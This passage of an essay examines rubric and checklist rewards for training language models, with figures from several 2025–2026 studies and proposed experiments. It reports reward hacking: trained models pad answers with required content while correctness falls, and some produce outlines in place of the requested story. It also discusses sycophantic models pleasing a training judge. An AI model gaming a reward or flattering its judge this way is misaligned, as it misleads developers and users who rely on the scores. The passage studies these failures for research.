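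The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what they required. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and less than 9% went to correctness or things to avoid. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model had apparently learned to add material, and the rubrics did little to discourage this.

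The judges without a rubric were language models, so doctors or patients might not agree with them. The researchers also trained only once in each setting and didn't test whether changing the balance of the criteria would fix the problem. Still, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal. According to one LLM judge, rubric training raised the score for covering required content by 5.5 points and lowered the score on physicians' criteria by 28.1. According to another, the first score rose by 17.7 points and the second fell by 8.2. How serious the problem looks to a developer therefore depends heavily on which judge they use.

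Rubrics also have an advantage here, because people can inspect them. This did not prevent the failure, but it made the failure easier to diagnose, since Mahmoud and colleagues could sort the criteria and find a plausible cause in the wording and weights. An ordinary reward model with the same bias toward long, complete answers has no criteria to sort, so finding the bias would have taken experiments such as editing answers and comparing the scores.

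### Weights are still choices

In the tax example, answer A won by 0.8 to 0.7. If the example criterion were worth 4 points instead of 2, the total weight would be 12, and A would get 8/12 = 0.67 and B would get 9/12 = 0.75. B would then win despite its wrong figure, though the wording of the three criteria would not change. Readers therefore can't tell which answer wins from a published list of criteria without weights, just as they can't tell from a constitution which principle prevails in a conflict.

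Researchers set the weights in several ways, and the choice can affect results. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) follows earlier work on rubrics in sorting criteria into categories such as essential, important, optional and pitfall. Other methods adjust the weights during training. *MatrixReward* (2026) instead compares answers with one another on each criterion and derives a reward from the resulting table. Models trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for a method that adjusts the weights and 56.1 for one that scores each answer separately. The methods also differ in how they collect judgments, so weights account for only part of the gap. Readers could not tell from the published criteria alone which of these models to expect.

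Weights can't make up for a missing criterion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, weighting the criteria barely changed the score on physicians' criteria, which was 25.3 with weights and 26.0 without. Adding a criterion about whether the answer was appropriate raised it to 34.2. The untrained model had scored 54.1, so most of the drop from training remained even with the better rubric.

In AutoRule, Wang and Xiong chose to give every rule the same weight, so a rule about ethics and legal compliance counts as much as one about keeping to the plot of a story. They also had to decide how much the whole list should count relative to the reward model. They disclose their numbers, which is better than leaving them hidden inside a network, but they chose them to match the typical size of the reward model's scores and to keep training stable, not to estimate how much people care about the rules.

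### Qualities that are hard to list

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest why their rubrics mostly list things to include. Fairly few facts belong in a good answer, but an answer can be misleading, bloated, off the point or overconfident in many ways. A developer can add "does not ramble" to the rubric, but a judge will find this harder to check than whether the answer mentions a drug's dose.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) favors checklists but reports the same difficulty. The researchers wanted objective requirements that each covered one thing, because these are the easiest to verify. In early experiments, models trained to complete such checklists sometimes produced an overview of the answer instead of the answer. For example, an outline of a story can mention every required element, and the checklists didn't require an actual story.

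In some tasks, it is easier to find faults in a finished answer than to write criteria in advance. *When Rubrics Fail* examines virtual try-on, where a model generates a picture of a person wearing a given garment. There is no ideal picture from which to derive a rubric. A reward based on the errors a judge finds in each picture outperformed a rubric on every measure and needed half as many calls to the judge. Developers can still read a list of errors, so the result is an objection to writing criteria in advance, not to explanations in general. But because each list covers only one picture, developers have no general rule to examine before training.

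How much of a preference written criteria can capture depends on the task. Even where Spangher and colleagues estimated that they could capture most of it, the estimate relied on a trained network to combine many criteria. A developer with a dozen hand-written criteria will probably miss more. Developers can use an ordinary reward model alongside the criteria, as AutoRule does, so that the score can reflect qualities nobody has named, but then they can't fully explain the total score.

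### A comparison that would settle it

Most of the evidence so far comes from cases where an explanation helped, or might have, and from training experiments in which no developer read the explanations. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of rubrics as a training signal. It trains a rubric-based reward model on preference pairs, uses it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compares the result with the same model trained on ordinary reward models such as Skywork and ArmoRM. This comparison can show that scoring answers criterion by criterion produces a better model, but not that the criteria helped because people could read them.

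A fuller experiment would separate the effect of readability from the effect of the reward's form. A researcher could start from one set of preference labels and train the same language model with an ordinary reward model, with rules extracted from the labels, and with the same rules after a developer has read and edited them. In a fourth condition, a developer would spend the same amount of time reading response pairs and correcting labels, without any rules. If the unedited rules did as well as the edited ones, the benefit would come from the form of the reward. If the edited rules did better than both the unedited rules and the corrected labels, readability would have helped.

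People should judge the results on new prompts, without a rubric and without knowing which model wrote which answer. The researcher should also choose in advance tests for known faults, such as flattery, unsafe compliance and factual errors, since a sycophantic model could otherwise win again. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a useful check during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score answers to unfamiliar prompts. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to please the training judge.

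A second experiment could test whether explanations help developers notice faulty data. The researcher would plant a fault in a preference dataset, for example by changing some labels so that flattering answers win, and ask teams of developers whether the data are fit for training. One group of teams would get only win rates and a reward model. A second would also get a list of features or principles, and a third would get a list of the same length with plausible but wrong entries. All the teams could read as many response pairs as they had time for. The researcher would count how often each group found the planted fault and how often it "fixed" a harmless preference. The third group is needed because developers may search more carefully when given any list, and because a convincing wrong explanation could leave them worse off than scores alone.
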